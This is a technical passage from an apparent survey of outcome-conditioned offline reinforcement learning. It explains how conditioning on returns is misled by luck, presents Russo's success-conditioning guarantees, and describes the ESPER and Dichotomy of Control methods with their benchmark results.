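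Dynamic programming solves this easily. A van at the bridge can earn 1 point, so the road from the north depot to the bridge is also worth 1 point. Researchers call this *stitching*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists trouble with stitching among the limitations of Decision Transformers, along with their dependence on good data and a carefully chosen target.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair that replaces the usual rule for updating the target. At every step, the method sets the target to the highest remaining return that the data contain for the current situation. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, this raised the total score of a simple return-conditioned network from 524, with the best of three fixed targets, to 602.

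They also describe a way to relabel the runs by replacing the remaining return at each step with the reward for that step plus the best remaining return found anywhere in the data for the next situation, if that sum is higher. In the courier example, one pass changes the label on the road to the bridge from 0 to 1. A policy conditioned on a remaining return of 1 at the north depot then drives to the bridge and, conditioned on 1 again, turns east. In a deterministic task, $H-1$ such passes are enough to match the best policy that uses only actions found in the data, and by then the procedure is very close to dynamic programming.

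The repair can make luck a bigger problem, because the highest return recorded from a situation may be the luckiest one. In the slot-machine game, the method would condition on a return of 5 and always play the worst machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can fail when outcomes depend on chance, and they leave a theoretical solution as an open problem.

### Why the standard benchmarks hid the problem

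The locomotion and Atari benchmarks where outcome conditioning had its early successes are deterministic or nearly so. *You Can't Count on Luck* points out that a sequence of actions that reached a goal once in a deterministic environment will reach it again. Copying successful runs is therefore a sound strategy in such tasks, and a benchmark made up of them can't distinguish a policy that learned what works from one that would also copy lucky gambles.

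On these benchmarks, conditioning on outcomes may also help less than it appears to. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, withheld the reward until the end of each run on nine walking and running datasets. The Decision Transformer averaged 75.4, compared with 40.8 for conservative Q-learning. But a small network that imitated the top 10% of runs averaged 78.2 and beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets. In a deterministic task, selecting the best runs to imitate is most of what a method needs to do to perform well.

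### Where chance comes in

Many real tasks involve other people, such as drivers, opponents and customers. A customer may accept an offer one day and reject the same offer the next.

Hidden information has the same effect, even in a world that follows fixed rules. If the policy's inputs don't show whether a road is closed, the closure is effectively random for the policy. Giving the policy more information, such as the courier's traffic report, can therefore lower $\varepsilon$.

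The reward can also be noisy when everything else is predictable. For example, two examiners may give the same essay different marks. A language model that learns from people's ratings faces the same kind of noise, even though adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text.

### Recent results in tasks with chance

*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) tested both kinds of method on a simulated mobile phone network. The policy adjusted which of three base stations served five moving users. The full dataset contained 500 runs by an expert policy and 500 by a mediocre one. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches acting at random.

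| Condition | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Users move within small areas | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Users move freely | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| Users move freely, half the expert runs removed | 59.9 | 81.4 |
| Users move freely, noisy rewards | 47.7 | 94.0 |

When users moved freely, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by chance, so a high return was weaker evidence of good decisions. This did little harm while expert runs were plentiful. Removing half the expert runs raised the share of lucky mediocre runs among the high returns, which probably explains the Decision Transformer's drop to 59.9. Removing half the mediocre runs instead left it at 81.7.

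Random fading of the radio signal made the rewards noisy but didn't change the situation that followed. Only the label became less reliable, and the Decision Transformer lost more than 30 points. Each score is an average over 30 test runs, with a standard deviation of about 50 or more when users moved freely. The three-point gap in that condition is therefore meaningless, and the gap with fewer expert runs is only suggestive. The 46-point gap with noisy rewards is hard to attribute to chance in the test runs.

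Other results favour return conditioning. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) reports that in a simulation of traffic signals on an 8-by-8 grid, travel time was 248.5 seconds with the Decision Transformer, compared with 287.6 with implicit Q-learning and 298.4 with conservative Q-learning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a pricing experiment in which a shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items to a random number of buyers. The training data came from 500 runs of a sensible pricing policy with some random variation. A simple return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible average return, and the Decision Transformer earned 96.3%. Two value-based methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, earned 92.6% and 91.8%. When the prices in the data were almost entirely random, both return-conditioned policies fell to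 about 86%, while the value-based methods stayed near 92%.

Conditioning on the return probably had little to do with the good scores, though. Plain imitation, which ignores returns, earned 96.8% on the sensible data, about the same as the return-conditioned policies. It also stayed at 95% or above on the nearly random data, where the most common price in each situation was still a good one. The return-conditioned policies did well when the pricing in the data was already good.

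## Choosing what counts as success and how high to ask

Many developers simply filter for successes, and Russo proved that this can't make a policy worse, provided that "success" means what the developer wants. If the courier firm wants both parcels to arrive on time, and its label marks the mornings when both did, a policy that imitates those mornings will deliver both on time at least as often as the old one. This is the strongest defence of the method, because it implies that the slot-machine failures come from the choice of label. Russo also shows exactly how much the method improves a policy.

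### What imitating successes maximises

In Russo's setting, every run ends in success or failure, and chance may affect which. Let $V(s)$ be the behaviour policy's chance of success from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its chance if it takes action $a$ there and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. With these symbols, Bayes' rule for the policy $\pi_+$ that imitates successes becomes

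$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

If an action succeeds 10% more often than the average, in relative terms, its probability goes up by 10%.

Switching to the best action everywhere at once is risky in a run with many decisions, even if the developer knows all the advantages. An advantage measures the effect of changing one decision and then following the old policy. A policy that changes many decisions may end up in situations where the old figures no longer hold. *Trust-region* methods therefore search for the policy with the most advantage among those that stay close to the old one. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, use this principle, and the developer has to choose how far the policy may move.

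Russo's theorem states that imitating successes solves a problem of the same kind. The quantity it maximises is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the average number of times per run that the behaviour policy is in situation $s$. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the policy moves in one situation:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2.$$

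This is the average squared relative change in the action probabilities. The limit on it comes from the *action-influence*,

$$\mathcal I(s)=\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2,$$

which measures how much the chance of success varies with the action. It is the variance of that chance divided by the square of its average, or the squared coefficient of variation. It is zero if all actions succeed equally often, and also if the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

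The theorem shows that $\pi_+$ has the highest $L(\pi)$ of all policies whose total chi-squared divergence is no larger than the total action-influence. Both totals weight each situation by how often it occurs in successful runs. The data determine this limit, so the developer has nothing to tune.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When the sum of squared relative changes in the action probabilities is limited, the greatest improvement comes from making each relative change proportional to the action's relative advantage, $A/V$. Bayes' rule makes each relative change exactly $A/V$, and the squares of these changes add up to exactly the limit.

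### Three quantities that are always equal

The same algebra gives a stronger result, which holds in every situation separately. Since the relative change in each probability is $A/V$, the chi-squared divergence equals the action-influence. The average advantage of the new policy's actions is

$$\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)A(s,a)=\frac{1}{V(s)}\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)^2,$$

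because the old policy's advantages average to zero. Dividing by $V(s)$ gives the action-influence again. So the relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are the same number.

In the courier firm's log, which is a convenient check, both parcels arrived on time on 50% of the ring-road mornings, 75% of the centre mornings and 55% of all mornings.

- The action-influence is $0.8\times(0.05/0.55)^2+0.2\times(0.20/0.55)^2\approx0.033$.
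- Imitating the successes moves the ring road from 0.8 to 0.727 and the centre from 0.2 to 0.273, a chi-squared divergence of 0.033.
- The share of fully successful mornings rises from 55% to 56.8%, a relative gain of 3.3%.

In a run with several decisions, the identity gives the gain from changing one decision and then returning to the old behaviour. Using the new policy for the later decisions too can only add to this gain. The chance of success therefore never falls, and from every situation it rises by a proportion of at least $\mathcal I(s)$. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the same update also never lowers the expected return in tasks that give graded rewards along the way.

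The identity is useful in practice because anyone who has both policies can measure how far they differ. Russo suggests evaluating both on successful trajectories held out of training and summing the chi-squared divergence between them at each step, which requires no new runs or labels. If the total is small, the trained policy has improved very little.

### Safe, but sometimes almost motionless

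Russo's own example shows how small the improvement can be. A player chooses between two slot-machine arms, one of which succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The behaviour policy pulls each half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Of its successes, 49.5% came from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, and the trained policy copies those proportions. Its success rate is

$$0.495\times0.495+0.505\times0.505=0.50005.$$

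The gain is 0.00005, while always pulling the better arm would have gained 0.005, so the method has closed 1% of the gap. The action-influence is $(0.005/0.5)^2=0.0001$, which matches the relative gain. Enough data would easily show which arm is better, but the method never compares the arms. It only uses how often the player pulled each arm on the successful tries, and those frequencies are nearly the same as for all tries.

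Progress can also fall short when the choice of action matters a great deal, if the good action is rare. In the even-split example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the behaviour policy takes the good action on only a tenth of its tries. The action-influence is very high, about 1.8, and conditioning raises the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5. But always taking an action that had probability $p$ requires a chi-squared divergence of $1/p-1$ from the behaviour policy. Here that is 9, and conditioning produces a divergence of only about 1.8.

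Other ways of measuring change let a new policy take rare actions much more often. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times, and the limit on change is 1. Under a chi-squared limit, a new policy can give that action a probability of about 1%. Under a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative based on logarithms, the probability can reach about 16%. TRPO uses this divergence in the reverse direction, which heavily penalises dropping an action that the old policy took. A chi-squared limit allows a policy to drop actions freely, as long as it shifts to actions the old policy took often.

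Brun and Sun argue that this slowness "can be viewed as a feature", because it keeps learning stable. That is a fair argument for a developer who fears that a new policy will misbehave, but it is less reassuring when the logs come from mediocre drivers.

### A faithful label for graded returns

Some tasks give a numerical score, such as 0, 1 or 2, or a loss of 15 points, instead of a success or failure. Russo extends his guarantee to these tasks by defining a "faithful label". The developer rescales the returns to between 0 and 1, then randomly marks each run as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A run with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting as a success. A policy's probability of success therefore equals its average rescaled return, so raising one raises the other.

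The slot-machine game from *You Can't Count on Luck* has returns from −15 to 5. Adding 15 and dividing by 20 turns them into success probabilities.

| Action | Possible returns | Chance of a success label | Successes in 200 runs | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big machine | 5 or −15 | 1 or 0 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Small machine | 1 or −6 | 0.8 or 0.45 | 125 | 0.32 |
| Sure point | 1 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.42 |

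The new policy averages about −1.69, compared with −2.17 for the behaviour policy. It moved in the right direction on all three actions, because a run that lost 15 points now counts against the big machine as much as a run that won 5 counts for it. But it still gambles more than half the time, and asking for a return of exactly 1 did far better.

Instead of drawing labels at random, a developer can keep every run and weight it by its rescaled return. This gives the same policy with unlimited data and less noise with a small dataset. Eysenbach and colleagues had already described random labels of this kind in 2022 and showed that training on them amounts to reward-weighted regression.

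The choice of scale still matters. Suppose the rules of the game also allowed a loss of 95 points, which had never occurred, and the developer rescaled from −95 to 5 to be safe. The success probabilities of the three actions would become 0.90, 0.925 and 0.96. These are so close that the new policy would average −2.10, barely better than before, even though the label is just as faithful. The best choice for the bottom of the scale is the lowest return that can really occur.

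### What a cruder label gains and risks

Most developers don't draw labels at random. They set a threshold and imitate the runs above it, or keep the best 10%. Russo treats any such rule as a *proxy* for the faithful label and works out what it does to the real objective. Write $\tilde{\mathcal I}$ and $\tilde A$ for the action-influence and the advantages under the proxy. In any situation, the improvement from using the proxy, measured in real advantage and divided by the improvement from the faithful label, is

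$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}}\;\times\;\operatorname{Corr}\big(A(s,a),\tilde A(s,a)\big).$$

The square root is the amplification, which is large when the proxy distinguishes the actions more sharply than the faithful label does. The correlation, taken over the behaviour policy's actions, is the alignment. It is 1 if the proxy's advantages rise and fall in proportion to the real ones, and negative if the proxy tends to give higher advantages to actions that are worse on average.

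The slot-machine game has only one decision, so the formula accounts for the whole change in the average. The faithful label raised the average by 0.47 points, and each proxy raises it by that amount times the two factors.

| A run counts as a success if it returns | Amplification | Alignment | Product | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (faithful label) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.69 |
| −6 or more | 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.2 | −1.60 |
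| 1 or more | 1.8 | 0.91 | 1.7 | −1.38 |
| exactly 1 | 4.3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 7.4 | −0.81 | −6.0 | −5.00 |

Asking for a return of exactly 1 works well because the big machine never returns 1, the small one returns it half the time, and the sure point always does. These probabilities happen to have almost the same order and spacing as the actions' true average returns. Asking for 5 separates the actions even more sharply, but selects the worst one.

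Russo's guarantee holds even in the last row if success means a return of 5. The chance of that return rises from one in six to one in two, a relative gain of 2, which exactly equals the chi-squared divergence. A large policy change therefore indicates improvement only on the label that the developer used, and measuring the change can't show whether that label was the right one.

In the courier example, any label that favours one road over the other has an alignment of 1 or −1, because two actions can only be ranked correctly or in reverse. The label "both parcels on time" ranks the roads correctly and amplifies the gain by a factor of 2.4, raising the average from 1.30 points to 1.32, compared with 1.31 for a faithful label. The label "exactly one parcel on time" reverses the ranking and sends every van to the ring road.

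### Raising the bar

Russo uses a game with 100 slot-machine arms to show what happens as the threshold rises. Each arm pays between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payouts are near 0 or near 1. The last arm pays 0.9 on average, and most of its payouts are close to 0.9. The behaviour policy chooses among all 100 arms at random.

The original policy, which picks the good arm 1% of the time, averages 0.504. Conditioning on a faithful label raises the good arm's share to only 1.8% and the average to 0.507. A moderate-to-high threshold gives a considerably larger gain. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and all 99 ordinary arms have, for simplicity, the same distribution from the middle of Russo's range, the good arm passes 92% of the time and each ordinary arm 30%. The good arm's share then rises to 3% and the average to 0.512.

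At a threshold of about 0.97, however, the good arm and the ordinary arms pass equally often, and the policy gains nothing. At 0.99, the good arm passes only 1.5% of the time, while the ordinary arms pass 6.4% of the time, and the average drops to 0.501, below its starting value. Among the ordinary arms, those with the most extreme results gain most, although their averages are no higher.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, give a formula for this effect in a method for training language-model agents. The method draws a few recent runs at random, keeps the best of them and imitates those. For returns that follow a normal distribution, it approximately treats an action with average return $\mu$ as though it paid

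$$t+w\,(\mu-t),$$

where $t$ is the typical score needed to be kept and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. For an action whose return never varies, $w$ is 1, and it shrinks towards 0 as the return gets noisier. Noise therefore pulls every action's apparent value towards the threshold. If the threshold is 8, a steady action that pays 6 looks like 6, while an action that pays 2 on average with $w=0.25$ looks like 6.5 and wins.

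If an action averages more than the threshold, noise makes it look worse instead of better. The bias is also bounded, because noise cannot make an action look better than the threshold itself. The exponential scores in control as inference have no such limit, so a single huge prize can dominate them.

De Vries and colleagues tested this with an arm that averaged 10 and a distractor that averaged 0 but varied far more. As the distractor's noise increased, their policy chose the better arm less often, until it chose at random. A policy trained with GRPO, a common method that weights each run by how far its return exceeds its group's average, kept choosing the better arm, provided the learning rate was lowered as the noise increased. They conclude that their method is less suited to tasks with a lot of noise that no policy can remove. If the noise instead comes from a lack of experience, they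 consider some attraction to uncertain actions useful because it makes the policy explore.

Dambreville (2018), in *Cross-Entropy method*, compared return weighting with a threshold method that repeatedly samples choices, keeps the best 10% and refits the sampling policy to them. In one example, one choice returns 2 or −2 with equal chance and the other always returns 1. Out of 100 samples, about 25 return 2, so the ten samples kept are all lucky gambles, and the policy ends up always picking a gamble worth 0 on average. Dambreville then generated 1,000 random problems with 100 choices each. Keeping the top 10% reached 93.9% of the best possible average return, and weighting every sample by its return reached 99.1%. A sharp threshold can gain more than a faithful label in a single round, but its bias can build up over many rounds.

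### Setting the bar too low

A filter that always keeps a fixed share of runs can fail in another way when the returns are only 0 or 1. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, de Vries and colleagues drew five runs at a time and kept the best one, two or three. Keeping one or two worked about as well as GRPO and PPO. When they kept three, the success rate climbed to around 0.4 and then collapsed. Whenever fewer than three of the five runs had solved the puzzle, the filter also kept failures, and the model learned to imitate them. That lowered the success rate, so the filter kept even more failures. Where a task has a yes-or-no result, keeping only the successes, however few, avoids this.

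No equally simple rule exists for graded returns, because the right threshold depends on how each action's average return compares with its chance of reaching the threshold. Those averages are the action values that people adopted outcome conditioning to avoid estimating. A developer who can't estimate them can use a faithful label and accept slow progress. Raising the threshold can speed up progress when returns aren't very noisy, but the developer then has to check the policy's average return in fresh runs, since its rate of reaching the threshold will improve whether or not the average does.

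### Where the guarantee stops

Russo's equalities describe the policy that a perfect learner would extract from unlimited data. With a finite log, the policy can get worse. If someone chooses at random between the two arms from the 0.495 and 0.505 example 20,000 times, the worse arm still has about a one-in-six chance of producing more of the successes. The trained policy would then slightly favor that arm.

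Training error matters too. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the trained network's average penalty on successful runs exceeds the lowest possible one. Russo shows that its success rate differs from that of the exact policy $\pi_+$ by at most

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2},$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which $\pi_+$ visits any situation more often than the successful runs did. (The proof needs this ratio, although the paper's main text prints it upside down.) When actions have fixed results, as when a language model adds a word to a text, $M$ is 1. When chance plays a part, the successful runs contain few of the situations that follow bad luck, so $M$ can be large, and the policy may have had little practice at recovering from them. Even with $M=1$, the bound guarantees an improvement in the two-armed example only if $\Delta$ is below about five billionths.

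The theorem also assumes that the policy's inputs include everything that guided the recorded choices. In the puzzle with the prize and the frog, every recorded run succeeds and the label is perfectly faithful, but a policy without the expert's knowledge does much worse than the expert. Russo notes that if the data come from several policies, the situation may have to include the whole history of the run.

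Finally, the guarantee is relative to the mixture of policies that produced the data, which may perform worse than some of those policies. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with two goals that call for different actions, each starting with its own reasonably good policy. Outcome conditioning pools the data from both, which mixes the two policies into one, and then reweights the mixture for each goal. The reweighting improves on the mixture, as the theory requires, but not enough to make up for the pooling. The resulting policies earn about 13% less reward than the ones that collected the data.

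## Conditioning on what the policy controls

All the labels so far depend on the return of a single run, which includes that run's luck. A developer can avoid this by changing the *conditioning statistic*, the quantity that a program computes from each trajectory and gives to the policy in training. In the slot-machine game, every run on the small machine could get the label −2.5, the machine's average, whether the player won or lost. The label would then depend only on which machine the player chose.

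### When a policy can deliver what the target promises

A policy is *consistent* if it achieves, on average, the target it is given. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an inconsistent policy. One action always yields 10 points, and the other yields 100 points with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A return-conditioned policy given a target of 100 chooses the second action and receives 1 point on average.

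A theorem in *You Can't Count on Luck* describes which statistics avoid this. A policy reliably achieves a target if and only if knowing the target doesn't help to predict the environment's next step. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to and including situation $s_t$, and let $z$ be the target. The condition is

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z)=P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

at every point in the runs with label $z$. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained policy that can see the whole history.

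In the slot-machine game, the return fails this test because a return of 1 on the small machine reveals that the player won. The machine's average return passes because the label −2.5 reveals only which machine the player chose, and the test already treats that choice as known.

The proof compares two products. Among the recorded runs with label $z$ from a given start, the probability of a particular run $\tau$ is

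$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\;\times\;\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z).$$

When the policy acts with target $z$, the probability of the same run is

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\;\times\;\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

If the condition holds, the two products are equal, so the policy reproduces the recorded runs with label $z$ in their original proportions. All of those runs achieved $z$. Conversely, if the policy reproduces the runs in those proportions, the environment's probabilities must agree at every step.

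The "only if" half depends on this strict meaning of achieving a target. Suppose a driver starts the van, and a dispatcher then flips a coin to choose one of two depots. At each depot, one road always gets the parcel there on time and the other never does. In the training data, drivers took the good road half the time at the first depot and 10% of the time at the second. A policy asked for an on-time delivery takes the good road at both depots and never fails. But the on-time label still helps to predict the coin, because five out of six on-time runs went to the first depot. For a policy to hit the target every time, it is enough that the target doesn't rule out anything the environment might do next.

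Any statistic satisfies the condition in a fully deterministic task, because the history and the action determine the next step. A label that is the same for every run also satisfies it, but a policy trained on that label only copies the behaviour policy. A useful statistic must therefore carry a lot of information about the actions without carrying any about luck.

### Grouping the runs by action

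In the slot-machine game, a developer can find such a statistic by hand. The developer groups the 600 runs by action and labels each run with its group's average return: −5 for the big machine, −2.5 for the small one and 1 for the sure point. All 200 runs labeled 1 took the sure point, so a policy conditioned on 1 always takes it and earns 1.

The new labels also make the target easier to choose. When the labels were individual returns, the highest was 5, and asking for it produced the worst policy. The highest group average is 1, which the policy can actually earn. In the courier firm's log, the labels would be 1.25 for the ring road and 1.5 for the centre. A policy asked for 1.5 always drives through the centre, whereas one asked for a return of 2 did so on only 27% of mornings.

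Grouping by hand becomes impractical in longer tasks. A 20-step run with two actions to choose from at each step has about a million possible action sequences. The sequence can also reveal luck if the player reacted to that luck. In Connect Four, for instance, a player who blocks a column probably did so because the opponent had just played there.

### How ESPER learns the groups

*You Can't Count on Luck* presents a method called ESPER, which learns the groups from the data. It has three phases.

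In the first phase, a network called the encoder reads a complete run and assigns it to a group $c$. A second network predicts each action from the history and the group. A third, the dynamics model, predicts the next situation from the history, the action and the group. In slightly simplified notation, the dynamics model minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,c)\big],$$

while the encoder and the action predictor minimise

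$$\mathbb E\big[-\beta_1\log p(a_t\mid h_t,c)+\beta_2\log q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,c)\big].$$

The first term rewards groups that make the actions easy to predict. The second is the dynamics model's loss with the sign reversed, so it penalizes the encoder whenever the groups improve that model's predictions. The developer sets the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

The table shows how the two terms work together in the slot-machine game. It gives the encoder's loss for four ways of grouping the runs, assuming perfectly trained networks and both weights set to 1. The machine's result counts as the next situation.

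| Grouping | Action term | Next-step term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs together | 1.10 | −0.46 | 0.64 |
| By return | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| By action and result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By action | 0 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

Grouping by action has the lowest loss because the group determines the action without revealing each machine's result to the dynamics model. Grouping by both action and result determines the action equally well, but it also reveals the result.

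In the second phase, another network $f$ learns the average return of each group by minimising the squared error,

$$\mathbb E\big[(R-f(c))^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the return of the individual run. The average return of a group's runs is the prediction with the smallest squared error.

The third phase is ordinary outcome conditioning with $f(c)$ as the label. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t,f(c))\big],$$

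and the user then asks for a high average return.

### ESPER on three games

The paper tested ESPER on the slot machines, Connect Four and 2048. The datasets contained 100,000 steps for the slot machines, one million for Connect Four and five million for 2048. The table shows the average return for each method.

| Game | ESPER | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
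| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

ESPER's policy was also a transformer, so its lead over the Decision Transformer comes mainly from the labels. If we ignore draws, the Connect Four scores correspond to about one loss in 200 games for ESPER and one in ten for the Decision Transformer. Conservative Q-learning did as well as ESPER on the slot machines, where comparing three averages is enough, but worse on the longer games.

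The paper's text gives a score of no more than 0.2 for return conditioning on Connect Four, but its table lists 0.80 for the Decision Transformer. The lower number probably belongs to a different network, since return conditioning scored 0.24 in the appendix, where a plain feed-forward network replaces the transformer. The figure to use for the Decision Transformer is 0.80, so ESPER still does better, but by much less than the score in the text would imply.

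These three games suit the method because each has a simple set of moves and a next state that a network can learn to predict. In games with more complicated dynamics, errors in the dynamics model would make the groups depend on luck again.

### A learned summary of the future

Dichotomy of Control, the method of Yang and colleagues, also removes luck from the label, but conditions the policy on a learned summary of the run instead of an average return. The summary $z$ is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from what happened in the run. The policy learns to predict each action from the history and $z$, by minimising

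$$\mathbb E\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\Big],$$

under two constraints at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0.$$

Here MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The constraints require that the summary not help predict the reward $r_t$ or the next situation once the history and the action are known. This is the earlier theorem's condition with the reward added.

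A network can't enforce the constraints directly, so the method turns them into a contest. A scoring network $f$ tries to give the reward and next situation that really followed a higher score than alternatives $\tilde r,\tilde s$ drawn from elsewhere in the data. The training loss gains the term

$$\beta\sum_t\mathbb E\Big[f(r_t,s_{t+1},z,h_t,a_t)-\log\mathbb E_{\tilde r,\tilde s}\exp f(\tilde r,\tilde s,z,h_t,a_t)\Big],$$

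which the scoring network tries to make as large as possible and the encoder as small as possible. The scoring network can identify some real outcomes from the history and action alone, and the encoder can't change that. It can only remove whatever extra help the summary provides. Telling real outcomes from random ones in this way is called *contrastive learning*.

A summary is a list of numbers, so a user can't simply type in a good one. A third network learns which summaries are common from a given start, and a fourth learns the value $V(z)$ by predicting a run's return from its summary. When the policy is used, a program draws many summaries, estimates the value of each and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

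The main theorem states that the policy is consistent for every summary in the data. If the constraints hold, then

$$V(z)=\text{the expected return of the policy given }z.$$

The proof uses the same two products as before. If the summary $z$ does not depend on luck, the policy reproduces the recorded runs with that summary, and $V(z)$ is their average return.

The theorem has two other assumptions. First, rewards and next situations must have the same probabilities in the data as when the policy is used. The courier firm would violate this if its drivers chose roads after listening to a traffic report that the policy doesn't receive. Second, training must be perfect, including the estimates of $V$. The program picks the summary with the highest estimate, and with limited data that estimate may be high by luck. Suppose 100 summaries each occur in 10 runs, and each run has a 50% chance of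 success. The chance that at least one summary will show nine or more successes is about two in three.

### Why an ordinary penalty on information isn't enough

Earlier methods had already limited the information in a learned summary. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses data into a short code, and its training loss includes a penalty for the amount of information in the code. Applied to runs, the penalty is

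$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_0)\big),$$

where $q$ describes the summary that the encoder gives to run $\tau$, and $p$ is the best guess at the summary from the starting situation $s_0$ alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between them grows with everything that the summary reveals about the rest of the run.

This penalty applies equally to information about the driver's actions and information about the traffic. Suppose the courier firm's drivers took the ring road on 80 mornings. On the 40 mornings when it was clear, they stayed on it and both parcels arrived on time. On the other 40, they met a jam and turned off. A summary that records "stayed on the ring road" predicts two of the driver's choices very well, but it also reveals that there was no jam.

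Such a summary would have an estimated value of 2, and one for the centre 1.5. The program would choose the summary with the higher value and send the van to the ring road, where it would meet a jam half the time and average only 1.25 points. Dichotomy of Control forbids the summary because it helps to predict the jam after the driver has chosen the ring road. A summary that records only the first choice would be allowed.

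Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. If it is large, the summary contains too little about the actions to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and if it is small, the summary includes information about luck. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of the driving method by Villaflor and colleagues, which used a VAE to describe possible futures.

### Results on slippery ice and noisy robots

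Yang and colleagues first tested their method on the even-split game from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. They varied $p$, the good action's share of the data, from 0.1 to 0.5 and drew 1,000 samples for each value. Return conditioning and filtering for successes again chose each action half the time, but Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average for every value of $p$. With only one action to summarise and no later choice that could reveal luck, the VAE did about as well for small $p$, but near 0.5 it became sensitive to the size of the penalty.

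The second test was FrozenLake, a game in which a player must cross a small grid of ice without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction with some probability and otherwise slips sideways. The experimenters collected 100 runs at each level of slipperiness from a trained player, replacing its moves with random ones 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.

When 30% of the moves in the data were random, the Decision Transformer, the VAE and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better than the other two at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the other two were hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still played reasonably well. So the method helped most when the data were poor. If most recorded runs are good, a policy can do well by copying them, whatever the label is.

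The last test used simulated robots from the standard locomotion benchmarks, which are normally deterministic. The experimenters added noise to each action before the simulator carried it out, and collected 1,000 runs per robot. They also tested the methods on a maze task with noisy rewards. Both the VAE and Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control had its clearest advantage on the harder robot tasks, such as the humanoid. On a simple reaching task, the VAE failed when its penalty had the usual weight of 1.

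These comparisons only roughly measure how much it helps to remove luck from the label. The Decision Transformer received one fixed target return per robot, such as 3,600 for the hopper, even though noise may have made that return hard to reach. Dichotomy of Control selected its summary with a learned value estimate, so some of its lead may come from a better way of choosing the target.

### An error in the theorem, and two objections to ESPER

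The first version of the theorem in *You Can't Count on Luck* also covered policies that see only the current situation. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in a deterministic game, where no label can reveal any luck. A player chooses left or right twice, and the second situation looks the same whatever the first choice was. One group contains the runs left–left and right–right, and the other contains left–right and right–left.

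If all four runs are equally common, a policy without memory can't reproduce the first group. In that group, each choice was left half the time and right half the time, so the policy chooses at random twice and ends up in the wrong group half the time. The revised paper acknowledges the error and uses the whole history.

Yang and colleagues show that their guarantee, which concerns only the average return, holds without memory as long as the current situation contains everything that affects later rewards and steps. Under this condition, the reward for each choice in the counterexample can't depend on the other choice, so the two rewards add up. Both groups then have the same average return, and mixing them up doesn't change it.

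They also object that ESPER doesn't account for noise in the rewards. Its dynamics model predicts only the next situation, so a group could reveal a lucky reward that doesn't affect that situation. In the mobile phone network from Helson and colleagues, for example, random fading changed the reward but not what followed. A natural fix would be for the dynamics model to predict the reward too, and Dichotomy of Control includes both the reward and the next situation.

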